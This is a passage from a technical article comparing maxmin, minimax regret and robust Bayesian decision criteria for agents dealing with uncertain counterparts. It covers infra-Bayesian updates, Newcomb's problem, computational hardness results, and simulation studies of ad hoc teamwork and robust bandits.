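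Under the infra-Bayesian update, the first world keeps a scale of 0.1 and gains an offset of 18, the payoff the agent would have expected from regular customers there. The second keeps a scale of 0.5 and gains an offset of 10. Trading is then worth 18 in the first world and 15 in the second, while declining is worth 18.2 and 12. Trading has the higher worst case, so the agent trades, as it had planned. The update then shifts and rescales these values so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1, which doesn't affect the choice.

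The offsets matter here because hostile strangers appear only in the world where the agent is already doing well, so guarding against them does not improve the plan's worst case. The scales reflect that the meeting was five times as likely in the second world. If the agent's beliefs are a single distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

The drawback of this consistency is that the guaranteed minimum applies only to the plan as a whole. On the morning of the meeting, the agent accepts a possible payoff of 0 when it could have secured 2. A designer who wants a guaranteed minimum for each encounter would have to add it as a constraint.

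### Counterparts that predict the agent

Some counterparts respond to the agent's policy and not just to its moves. Decision theorists study an extreme case called Newcomb's problem. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. An agent that treats the contents as independent of its choice takes both boxes, because the transparent box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains.

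Infra-Bayesianism handles the perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem by listing one environment for each prediction and giving the agent an infinite reward if the prediction is wrong. The adversary therefore never picks an environment with a wrong prediction. In the worst case, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one. This version works only if the agent doesn't randomise. If it tossed a coin to choose, either prediction could be wrong, so its expected reward would be infinite.

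By the same reasoning, an agent playing Chicken would commit to pushing if it were sure that the other player predicts its policy and plays the best response.

### Pessimism and trust

The simplest reason for the agent to assume the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open is that doing so gives it a guarantee. If the set of hypotheses is learnable and at least one is true, the agent's long-run average payoff comes close to that hypothesis's value or exceeds it. Assuming the best would give no such guarantee, because the agent's payoff would depend on the environment turning out to be favourable.

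Defenders of maxmin have also looked for support in learnability. They ask which rules for judging a credal set an agent could learn to follow, so that its shortfall vanishes as it becomes more patient. Maxmin is learnable for a broad range of problems in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Adding together the worst cases for two different reward functions gives a rule that is not learnable in general. Showing that almost every alternative fails would provide a new kind of argument for maxmin, separate from the axioms. But nobody has shown this, and the Hurwicz rule, which averages the best and worst cases, is also learnable. Learnability therefore rules out some alternatives but does not single out maxmin, and the case for maxmin still depends on wanting a guarantee.

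The theory also requires realizability, but in a weaker form, since one partial hypothesis has to be true instead of a complete model. Someone still has to write the list of hypotheses, and a more precise hypothesis gives a stronger guarantee but is more likely to be false.

One safeguard is to add to the agent's list the hypothesis that anything can happen. This hypothesis is always true, and its value is the agent's security value, so an agent that learns the enlarged list secures about that much in the long run. Appel and Kosoy's general framework allows this addition, but Kosoy's theorem for linear problems does not, because it requires every hypothesis to impose the same number of equations.

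Assuming the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open needn't make the agent overly cautious. The agent can take a weighted average of the worst cases under several partial hypotheses. A hypothesis on which the agent is ruined whatever it does then lowers the value of every option equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent can also include hypotheses that are favourable to the counterpart. In the market example, it could add "every seller in the South delivers". If that is true, the benchmark rises from 6 to 10. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis must do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

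Partial hypotheses can also express trust in a single counterpart. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, consider the hypothesis that after any round in which the agent cooperates, its counterpart cooperates with probability 0.9. This leaves open what the counterpart does after the agent defects. In the worst case, always cooperating averages 2.7 a round, compared with 1.85 for alternating between cooperation and defection and 1 for always defecting, so a maxmin agent that believed the hypothesis would always cooperate. An optimistic learner whose only other hypothesis was that anything can happen would start by cooperating. Under the trusting hypothesis, three defections in a row by the counterpart would have a probability of one in a thousand, so the learner would lose about 3 points in finding out that the counterpart always defects.

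Optimism can also make the agent permanently lose a counterpart's cooperation. Suppose the list includes a third hypothesis, that the counterpart cooperates nine times in ten whatever the agent does. Under that hypothesis defecting averages 3.7 a round, so the optimistic learner tries it first. A counterpart that never forgives will then defect in every later round. The regret bound does not cover this loss, because a hypothesis counts as true only if it holds after every possible history. With this counterpart, the third hypothesis fails after any history that contains a defection, so it does not count as true and the bound guarantees the agent only 1 a round. A designer could leave the hypothesis off the list, but the agent would then miss the extra point a round it could have gained against a counterpart that does cooperate regardless.

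## How hard each criterion is to compute

Appel and Kosoy proved good regret bounds for an algorithm that is too slow to use. Every criterion has some version of this problem, and how serious it is depends on the criterion and on what the agent is uncertain about.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n. When n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Few computer scientists expect such an algorithm to exist, so a proof of NP-hardness is a good reason to stop looking for a method that is fast and exact on every input.

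A hardness proof is a much weaker reason to give up on a particular input than to give up on a fast method for all inputs. Such proofs concern the worst inputs of each size, which researchers often construct for the purpose, and ordinary inputs may be far easier. A polynomial-time method isn't necessarily practical either, since the input itself may be enormous, as the payoff table for chess would be.

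### A linear program for the maxmin strategy

Finding a maxmin strategy for a payoff table is a linear program, which means maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Algorithms can do this in polynomial time. Let x_i be the probability of the agent's action i, let u(i, j) be its payoff when the counterpart plays j, and let v be the floor:

$$\max_{x,\,v}\; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i\, u(i,j) \ge v \;\text{ for every } j, \quad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x_i \ge 0$$

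One inequality per column is enough, because a counterpart that randomises can only average the columns.

Take the stranger table with the extra option Bet. Trade pays 10 if the stranger is reliable and 0 if hostile, Decline pays 4 or 2, and Bet pays 0 or 9. The inequalities are

$$10x_T + 4x_D \ge v, \qquad 2x_D + 9x_B \ge v$$

The best solution trades with probability 9/19, bets with probability 10/19 and never declines, for a floor of 90/19, or about 4.74. Every linear program has a dual, and this one's dual finds the counterpart's most damaging mixture, which is hostile with probability 10/19. Against that mixture, Trade and Bet each average 4.74 and Decline averages 2.95, so no strategy can guarantee more than 4.74.

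The table becomes unmanageable when each row is a complete plan for a long interaction. An agent that might face 100 separate yes-or-no decisions has about 10³⁰ plans. The standard remedy is the sequence form, which gives a weight to each sequence of the agent's own moves instead of a probability to each plan. Suppose an agent opens a negotiation with a high or low demand, and can insist or yield if the counterpart refuses a high one. Its weights satisfy

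$$w(\text{High}) + w(\text{Low}) = 1, \qquad w(\text{High, Insist}) + w(\text{High, Yield}) = w(\text{High})$$

To get the agent's expected payoff, multiply each ending's payoff by the agent's weight, the counterpart's weight and the probability of any chance events, then add the results. If the counterpart's weights are fixed, this sum is linear in the agent's weights, so a linear program can still find the maxmin strategy. A hundred yes-or-no decisions now need only about 200 weights.

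These equations assume perfect recall, meaning that players never forget their own moves or anything they have observed. If the agent could also insist after a low demand but no longer remembered which demand it had made, it would have to insist with the same probability q in both cases. Then w(High, Insist) = q · w(High) and w(Low, Insist) = q · w(Low). Each equation contains a product of two unknowns, so the program is no longer linear.

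Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues (2016), in *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall*, note that finding a maxmin strategy is NP-hard under imperfect recall and may involve irrational probabilities. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves that the problem is NP-hard without an opponent, even when the game is only three moves deep, with three actions at each decision. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) shows that the single-player problem is in general as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

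If the counterpart is forgetful too, even checking a proposed payoff floor can be hard, because the agent must find the most damaging reply the counterpart's memory allows. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) reports that approximating the maxmin value in this case is among the hardest problems in a class generally thought to extend beyond NP.

Designers still have a reason to let an agent forget irrelevant details, since this keeps its strategy small. Bošanský and colleagues' algorithm may need exponentially many steps, but it took at most a few minutes to approximate maxmin strategies for randomly generated games larger than toy examples. Random games are probably easier to solve than the ones in hardness proofs, and it is unclear whether real negotiations resemble random games.

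### What the agent can guarantee and what others can force

With several counterparts, the agent's maxmin value can differ from its minmax value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it by randomising independently while it best responds. A small game from Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values*, shows the difference. Two strangers each choose A or B, and the agent wins 1 if it correctly bets on one of three events:

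- both strangers choose A
- the first stranger chooses B
- the second stranger chooses B

If the agent places each bet with probability 1/3, it wins at least a third of the time whatever the strangers do. No strategy guarantees more, because strangers who coordinate secretly can make each bet succeed exactly a third of the time.

Strangers who can't coordinate do less damage. If each independently chooses A with probability p, the first bet wins with probability p² and each of the others with probability 1 − p. The strangers' best choice is p ≈ 0.618, which makes these probabilities equal. The agent then wins about 0.382 of the time, which is its minmax value, while its maxmin value is 1/3.

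The maxmin value is easy to compute for any number of counterparts. The agent treats them as a single opponent, each of whose moves is a combination of theirs, and solves the same linear program as in the two-player case. The payoff table already lists every combination, so merging the counterparts doesn't make the problem larger.

The minmax value is hard to compute because the opponents randomise independently, so the probability of each combination of their actions is the product of their separate probabilities. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves this hardness using the problem of colouring a network's points with three colours so that linked points always differ. In the paper's game, each of two players names a point and a colour. The third player wins by exposing an inconsistent colouring or by guessing which point a chosen opponent named. If a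 network of n points has a valid colouring, the first two players can pick points at random, colour them correctly, and hold the third player's expected payoff to 1/n. If it doesn't, the third player can always get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Computing the minmax value precisely enough to tell these cases apart would therefore determine whether the network can be coloured, which is an NP-hard problem.

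Hansen and colleagues strengthen the result by showing that, with n actions per player and payoffs of 0 or 1, approximating the value to within 1/n^ε is NP-hard for any constant ε above 0. The problem is easier if a fixed error such as 0.01 is allowed. Each stranger can then get close to the most damaging mixture by choosing uniformly from a list of actions whose length grows only with the logarithm of n. An algorithm can try all the lists in a time that grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. If the agent has only a few actions, an algorithm can solve the problem to high accuracy in polynomial time.

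An agent that only wants a payoff floor can compute it easily, but punishing others can be harder. LAFF deterred a bully by holding it to its security value, which is easy to compute with two players. Two agents that want to punish a third without secret coordination have to find the lowest payoff they can hold it to, which is the hard problem. Borgs and colleagues also show that finding even one equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

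### The extra work in minimax regret

To compute regret, the agent has to know how well it could have done against each possible counterpart. In a payoff table, this adds very little work. The agent finds the highest payoff in each column and then solves

$$\min_{x,\,R}\; R \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{i'} u(i',j) - \sum_i x_i\, u(i,j) \le R \;\text{ for every } j$$

along with the usual conditions on probabilities. In the table with Bet, the solution is the familiar mixture that trades with probability 10/19 and otherwise bets, for a largest regret of about 4.74. The maxmin agent used the same two probabilities the other way round, so the two rules nearly agree here.

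Hyafil and Boutilier use a program of this kind when an agent can list its counterparts' possible types. Each combination of types adds a best response and an inequality to the program, and ten counterparts with five possible types each have nearly ten million combinations.

An alternative is constraint generation, which first solves the problem with only a few of the inequalities. The algorithm then searches for the type combination that causes the most regret under this trial solution, adds the corresponding inequality, and solves again. When the search finds no violation, the solution is optimal. The algorithm often reaches this point after using only a small part of the full list. The search may require solving a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and this can take exponential time in the worst case.

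Hyafil and Boutilier used the method to design rules for an arbitrator who must decide what happens to a divorcing couple's painting. The arbitrator can give it to either spouse, hang it in a museum or burn it. A spouse who cares little about the painting values getting it at 2, the other spouse getting it at 0, the museum at 1 and burning at −10. A spouse who cares a lot values the same outcomes at 100, 0, 50 and −10. The arbitrator doesn't know how likely each type is and wants to maximize the couple's total payoff, but each spouse may lie.

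If only one spouse claims to care a lot, the best rule gives the painting to that spouse with probability 0.73 and to the other with probability 0.23, and burns it otherwise. If both make the claim, it burns the painting with probability 0.09. The risk of burning exactly cancels what a spouse who cares little would gain by exaggerating. The arbitrator's regret is largest, at 27.7, when one spouse cares a lot and the other doesn't.

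In sequential games, even measuring the regret of a given strategy can be hard. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* cites Chu and Halpern's proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether two players with a shared payoff but different information can reach a target. Suppose an agent can quit at the start for a guaranteed payoff of 0. Its regret from quitting is largest if the counterpart would have helped it as much as possible, and calculating the payoff it would then have received means solving Chu and Halpern's problem. So an auditor may find it easy to confirm an agent's payoff floor but very hard to confirm a limit on its regret, even in a game with perfect recall.

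### Credal sets and robust planning

A robust Bayesian can use the maxmin program if each inequality refers to a corner of the credal set instead of a column of the table. If the probability of a hostile stranger lies between 0.1 and 0.6, the corners are those two values. The robust Bayesian then chooses the same mixture of Trade and Bet as the maxmin agent and has the same floor, because the most damaging probability, 10/19, is inside the range. If the upper limit falls to 0.3, the robust Bayesian always trades and its floor rises to 7.

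Some credal sets have too many corners to list. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, describe credal sets by upper and lower limits on expected values, such as the highest and lowest forecasts from a panel of experts. Even simple limits can produce a huge number of corners. If there are 20 states and each has a probability of at most 0.1, a corner puts 0.1 on each of ten states, and there are 184,756 ways to choose them. Duality avoids the list:

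$$\max_{x,\,t,\,s \ge 0}\; t - 0.1\sum_j s_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i\, u(i,j) \ge t - s_j \;\text{ for every } j$$

Here t is a target payoff and s_j covers any shortfall in state j. The result is the agent's average payoff over its ten worst states, and the program needs only 21 variables besides the action probabilities.

Planning over time is harder. In a Markov decision process, the agent's action in each state determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. In a robust version, the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities, and a policy's value is its expected reward under the worst of them. How hard this value is to optimize depends on whether the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in any other.

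For rectangular sets, the agent can work backwards from one state to the next. If the adversary can also choose separately for each action, the value of state s satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

where γ is a discount factor below 1. The agent starts with any guess for V and applies the formula repeatedly, and each pass multiplies the error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 passes cut the error by a factor of 100. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains why this works. Under rectangularity, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process of its own, in which its actions are the possible transition probabilities. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that the time needed for a nearly optimal policy is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and in 1/(1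 − γ).

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof in which the agent has no choices. A token moves around a network, and the agent earns 1 whenever it is at the home point. The adversary sets the transition probabilities along the links. The probabilities of leaving each point must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of entering it, which links the adversary's choices across states. The adversary keeps the token away from home longest with a tour that visits every other point once before returning. Computing the agent's worst-case payoff therefore reveals whether the network has such a tour, which is an NP-hard problem.

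Even a very simple link between states can make a good policy hard to compute. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) studies an adversary that can make only a limited number of states deviate from their usual behaviour. Finding a good policy under this limit is NP-hard, even if each state's transition probabilities vary only along a line between two points.

Ties between states are natural when the uncertainty is about another agent, because a counterpart's character affects many situations at once. A designer can simplify the calculation by ignoring the ties and letting the adversary choose separately in every state. This gives a larger, rectangular set, so the resulting floor is still valid, but it may be much too low. Suppose a contractor divides its effort between two jobs, which yield the agent 10p and 10(1 − p) for some unknown share p, so the total is always 10. The rectangular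 set includes the case where the contractor puts no effort into either job, which lowers the floor to 0. The agent would then turn the contractor down for any safe alternative worth more than 0, even one worth less than the 10 it would get by cooperating.

### Regret in robust planning

Rectangularity helps minimax regret much less. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a policy whose largest regret is as small as possible is NP-hard, even when the adversary can choose transition probabilities separately for every state and action. Proving that a given policy's regret stays within a limit is already as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Regret compares two policies under the same transition probabilities. A choice that hurts the agent's policy may also hurt the policy it is compared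 with, so the adversary can no longer treat each state separately.

Checking only the extreme values of an unknown probability can miss the largest gap between two policies. In one of Engelen and colleagues' examples, the gap is x(1 − x)/(4 − x), where x is the unknown probability. The gap is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, and reaches its maximum of about 0.072 at an irrational value of x between them.

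Minimizing worst-case regret is still hard when the list of possible environments is finite. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves this by turning each clause of a logical formula into a separate environment. Each environment is like a customer who is satisfied if at least one of three particular yes-or-no choices suits them, and the agent must make all its choices without knowing which customer it is serving. Any single customer is easy to please, so the agent has zero regret only if one plan pleases them all. Finding such a plan is NP-hard. Because every customer's best payoff is equal, the same construction also makes it hard to maximize the worst-case payoff, so it doesn't show that regret is the harder criterion to compute.

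An agent can make the problem easier by comparing itself with a known baseline policy instead of the best policy for each environment. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret (2016)* shows that the easier problem is still NP-hard in general, but takes polynomial time if the agent knows exactly what happens under the baseline policy. This approach could suit a designer who is replacing a system with a long record.

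Engelen and colleagues also offer a practical method, in which they divide the uncertainty set into cells, compute a policy for each, and keep a small portfolio from which the agent selects as it gathers evidence. In one example, an actuator's unknown slip level lies between 0 and 1. A single setting has a largest regret of 1/4, a portfolio of three reduces this to 1/16, and a portfolio of five reduces it to 1/64. These figures apply only if the agent always picks the best member, so they exclude what it loses while finding out which member is best.

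### A fast learner for robust bandits

Learning adds to the difficulty, since the agent has to plan without knowing which credal sets are correct. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave a polynomial-time learner for a class of linear robust bandits, in which each hypothesis describes only part of the environment. In this class, the arms and the possible outcomes each form a ball, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. Like Kosoy's earlier algorithm, the learner keeps regret to order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

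Their simpler warm-up algorithm shows the main idea. If the agent combines an arm x and its average outcome y into one vector (1, x, y), the true equations confine these vectors to a flat subspace. The agent needs to learn enough of that subspace to choose well, but its observations are noisy. It therefore keeps an ellipsoid of vectors it regards as possible, which starts very small, and proceeds in blocks of n rounds:

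1. If some arm has no possible outcome inside the ellipsoid, the agent plays that arm for the whole block. Otherwise, it plays the arm with the best worst case among the outcomes inside.
2. After the block, it averages the outcomes it observed.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the agent stretches the ellipsoid to include it. If not, it changes nothing.

A small ellipsoid leaves out some of the adversary's options, so the agent starts out optimistic. If the average outcome stays inside, the agent has earned at least the worst case it expected, and its shortfall comes only from noise of about 1/√n per round. If the average falls outside, the agent may have lost up to order n points in that block. But every stretch multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so this happens only about log n times. Ignoring logarithmic factors, total regret is of order

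$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is smallest, at order T^(2/3), when n is about T^(2/3).

The full algorithm reduces this to order √T. It replaces the ellipsoid's hard boundary with a penalty for distant outcomes and ends a block as soon as the observed average is too far out. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement while working from the authors' notes.

Choosing an arm means finding the one with the best worst case, where the worst case is a minimum over outcomes. Duality simplifies this nested problem by turning the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single maximization. That maximization isn't convex, but it has only a few quadratic constraints, and a known algorithm solves such problems approximately in polynomial time.

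Small changes to the setting make it NP-hard:

- The outcomes form a simplex, the set of probability distributions over a list of results, instead of a ball.
- The arms form a polytope, a shape with flat faces such as a cube.
- The coefficients that multiply the outcome in the equations depend on the arm.

In each case, finding a good arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. When the arms form a cube, for example, each coordinate can represent a point in a network. Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis whose best arm divides the points into two groups with as many links as possible between them, and finding that division is NP-hard. The best arm may be at any of the 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional cube, even though the cube has only 2n faces.

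Easy planning doesn't guarantee easy learning either. In another of their examples, each hypothesis is that a particular group of k people all know one another, and the agent is rewarded for naming a group with many acquaintances. An agent that knows the hypothesis can name its group, but one that doesn't may see the same acquaintance network in every round and must then find k mutual acquaintances by itself, which is NP-hard.

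Many natural models of bargaining fall outside the fast case, because probabilities over a list of possible deals form a simplex, and separate limits on price, quantity and delivery date form a box. An agent with only a few arms can still use standard bandit algorithms. For tasks repeated in episodes, Appel and Kosoy left open whether any polynomial-time learner achieves regret of order √T. They cite one that does so in zero-sum games, but it needs to observe the opponent's actions.

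| Criterion | Setting | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Payoff table, any number of counterparts | Polynomial |
| Maxmin | Sequential game with one counterpart and perfect recall | Polynomial |
| Maxmin | Sequential game with imperfect recall | NP-hard |
| Minmax value | Payoff table, two or more independent counterparts | NP-hard to approximate closely |
| Minimax regret | Payoff table or listed types | Polynomial in the length of the list |
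| Minimax regret | Robust decision process, even with a rectangular set | NP-hard |
| Robust Bayesian | Payoff table, credal set given by corners or linear limits | Polynomial |
| Robust Bayesian | Robust decision process with a standard rectangular set | Polynomial for a near-optimal policy at a fixed discount factor |
| Robust Bayesian | Robust decision process with a general set | NP-hard, even to evaluate one policy |
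| Robust Bayesian, learning | Linear robust bandits with balls of arms and outcomes | Polynomial, with regret of order √T |
| Robust Bayesian, learning | The same with a simplex of outcomes or a polytope of arms | NP-hard |

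## Simulations with agents trained by each criterion

When an exact solution is too hard to compute, a designer can train an agent by trial and error and hope that it comes close to what a criterion recommends. Simulations show how close it comes, and they allow a cleaner comparison than Powers and Shoham's tournament, which pitted algorithms of quite different designs against each other. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) gave several agents the same partners and changed only the rule that decided how often each agent met each partner.

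Their algorithm assigns a probability β(σ) to every pairing σ of the agent with a partner, and alternates between two steps. The agent adjusts its strategy π to earn more under the current probabilities. The algorithm then shifts probability towards the pairings where the agent earns least or, in the regret version, where its regret is largest. The maxmin version aims at

$$\max_\pi \min_\beta \sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma)\, U(\pi, \sigma)$$

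where U(π, σ) is the agent's expected payoff in a pairing. The minimum covers every distribution over the listed pairings, so this agent is also a robust Bayesian that is sure its partner is on the list and knows nothing else. A third agent trained on a fixed uniform mix, like a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

### Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

The first experiment was a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players scored 4 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator scored 0. The nine training partners included a constant cooperator, a constant defector, two versions of tit-for-tat and a player that moved at random. Each agent also played a copy of itself, which made ten pairings. Villin and colleagues then tested the agents on 512 new partners, each a slightly altered version of a training partner.

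| Agent | Average payoff | Worst payoff | Worst regret | Average, new partners | Worst payoff, new partners | Worst regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Best response to the uniform mix | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Trained only against itself | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

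With the training partners, each of the first three agents did best on the measure it had trained for. The minimax regret agent gave up 0.74 of the guaranteed payoff and cut its worst regret by more than half.

The maxmin agent's worst payoff of 3 is the security value, since nobody can earn more than 1 a round from a constant defector. Its worst regret comes from playing its own copy, when each earns 3 but would earn 12 if both cooperated. As in the 100-round game, two strict maxmin agents never start to cooperate, so better training can't fix this. No other strategy in this game can keep the same worst payoff and have a lower worst regret, although Villin and colleagues suggest that one could.

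The agent had a second weakness, which did come from training. The algorithm chose defectors as opponents because the agent earned least against them, so the agent stopped meeting cooperators and never learned how to respond to one. The maxmin criterion gives no reason to learn this, because it treats all replies to a cooperator as equally good if they earn the agent at least 3. A designer could add a second objective, such as maximising the average payoff among strategies that guarantee 3.

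The maxmin agent also had the highest average with the new partners. This is weaker evidence for maxmin than it seems, because self-play was one of ten pairings in training but only one of 513 in the test, so the agent's failure to cooperate with its own copy hardly affected the test average. The best-response agent played roughly "cooperate until the partner defects", which would earn it about 12 with its own copy. Without the self-pairings, both agents average about 8.2 in training.

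The test also shows how far a guarantee extends beyond the training list. Villin and colleagues prove that if every new partner is within a distance ε of some training partner, the agent's worst payoff falls by less than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon\, T^2 M$$

where T is the number of rounds and M is the largest payoff in a round. In the test ε was 0.5, which allows a partner's chance of cooperating to differ by up to 25 percentage points in any situation. The formula then permits a fall of 11.25, so it guarantees nothing to an agent whose floor is 3. The floor held for a simpler reason. The training list included a constant defector, and an agent that learns to defect against it earns at least 1 a round from anyone who only defects.

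### Cooking with unfamiliar partners

The second experiment used a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and each earn 20 for every soup they deliver. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners with different levels of selfishness and risk aversion, then trained each agent with them for up to 40 million steps. They tested the agents with ten new partners made in the same way, and on scenarios from Melting Pot, a public benchmark for agents that must interact with unfamiliar agents.

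| Partners | Agent | Average payoff | Worst payoff | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Maxmin | 266.9 | 225.3 | 266.0 |
| Training | Minimax regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 230.7 |
| Training | Best response to the uniform mix | 209.7 | 96.8 | 357.6 |
| New | Maxmin | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| New | Minimax regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| New | Best response to the uniform mix | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
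| Melting Pot | Maxmin | 273.8 | 224.9 | 118.0 |
| Melting Pot | Minimax regret | 206.8 | 148.7 | 187.1 |
| Melting Pot | Best response to the uniform mix | 171.8 | 106.3 | 228.1 |

The maxmin agent had the highest average everywhere, and on the Melting Pot scenarios it even had the lowest maximum regret. These results depend as much on how well each agent learned as on its training objective. With perfect training, no agent could beat the best-response agent's average on the training partners, but the maxmin agent beat it by 57 points.

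Villin and colleagues suggest that poor regret estimates hurt the minimax regret agent. To measure regret, they estimated the best possible payoff with each partner by training a separate agent for 10 million steps, a quarter as many as the main agents. Suppose the best possible payoff with some partner is 400, the estimate is 200, and the agent earns 180. Its regret then appears to be 20 instead of 220, and the algorithm stops choosing a partner the agent still has a lot to learn from. Maxmin training doesn't need this estimate because it uses only the agent's own payoff. Villin and colleagues did not test this explanation by improving the estimates. They also suggest that concentrating on hard partners speeds up learning, which would help both worst-case agents. In one kitchen, the agent trained on the uniform mix still earned almost nothing in at least one pairing.

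Maxmin training worked better here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because the partners' goal was also to make soup, so the agent still learned to cooperate from the hardest pairings. The algorithm also chose a pairing at random 5 percent of the time, so the agent kept training with every partner.

The maxmin agent's worst payoff fell from 225.3 with the training partners to 66.0 with the new ones. Some of the new partners may have been worse cooks, but a designer who had promised 225 would still have been far off, because the guarantee covered only the training partners.

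### Partners that sabotage the task

A designer might try to cover more partners by having an algorithm search for the worst one. In cooperative tasks, this search tends to find a partner that sabotages the task. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), Lauffer, Shah and colleagues studied a game in which two players score by collecting coins of the same colour. The worst partner collects no coins, so every agent scores 0 against it. The security value is therefore 0, and every strategy is a maxmin strategy. An agent trained against this partner learned nothing and scored 0 with every partner.

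Their remedy is to allow only partners that are rational, in the sense that their strategy is a best response to somebody. A partner may insist on green coins, because that works well with another player who collects green, but it may not refuse to play. Lauffer and colleagues trained agents with and without this restriction and then tested them against new adversaries:

| Training | Against a rational partner that minimizes payoff | Against a rational partner that maximizes regret |
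|---|---|---|
| Worst payoff, any partner | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Worst payoff, rational partners | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Worst regret, any partner | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Worst regret, rational partners | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Only against itself | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The restriction made a much larger difference than the choice between payoff and regret. It also removed any guarantee against a partner that wants to wreck the task. The agent loses nothing in this game, since it could not have protected itself anyway, but in a game with a worthwhile safe option the designer would give up a meaningful guaranteed minimum payoff.

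Training a partner to maximize regret doesn't by itself prevent sabotage. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) explain in *ROTATE* that a partner can raise the agent's regret by working well with one player and ruining the game for everyone else. They tested this in a five-round game where the players score by matching, and either can end the game with a penalty for both. A partner trained to maximize regret was almost certain to end the game in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. When they instead rewarded a partner for staying useful to somebody in every situation that came up in training, it almost never ended the game.

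Agents trained with such partners had the highest average scores in five of six cooperative tasks. In the sixth, a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone, an agent trained against payoff-minimizing partners did best. The same method did worst in two tasks that require coordination. Preparing for the worst partner therefore seems to work well only when an agent can manage without its partner.

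### Robust Bayesian agents on two bandits

Aryal and colleagues built a small robust Bayesian agent that uses the infra-Bayesian update and tested it on two-armed bandit problems. In the interval bandit, each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The chance of a reward lies between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and an unknown process may change both chances before every pull. The robust agent always pulls the second arm, which gives an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first arm is better pulls that one and may average only 0.3.

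This comparison shows the danger of a bad prior, but we can infer little from it about Bayesian agents in general. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior also picks the second arm. If a minimax regret agent could randomise, it would instead pull the first arm three-eighths of the time, which would limit its expected regret to about 0.19 a pull and lower its guaranteed average to about 0.36.

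The robust agent would keep to the second arm even if the first yielded more for a thousand pulls in a row. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive. However, a learner with low external regret would also average at least 0.4 in the long run, and if the first arm kept yielding 0.7, its average would approach 0.7. The robust agent's caution is worthwhile only if the floor has to hold on every pull.

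In the trap bandit, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better-paying arm occasionally costs 1,000. The robust agent starts with an ordinary prior over which arm pays better, but has no prior over whether the world is risky.

| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
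|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Robust Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
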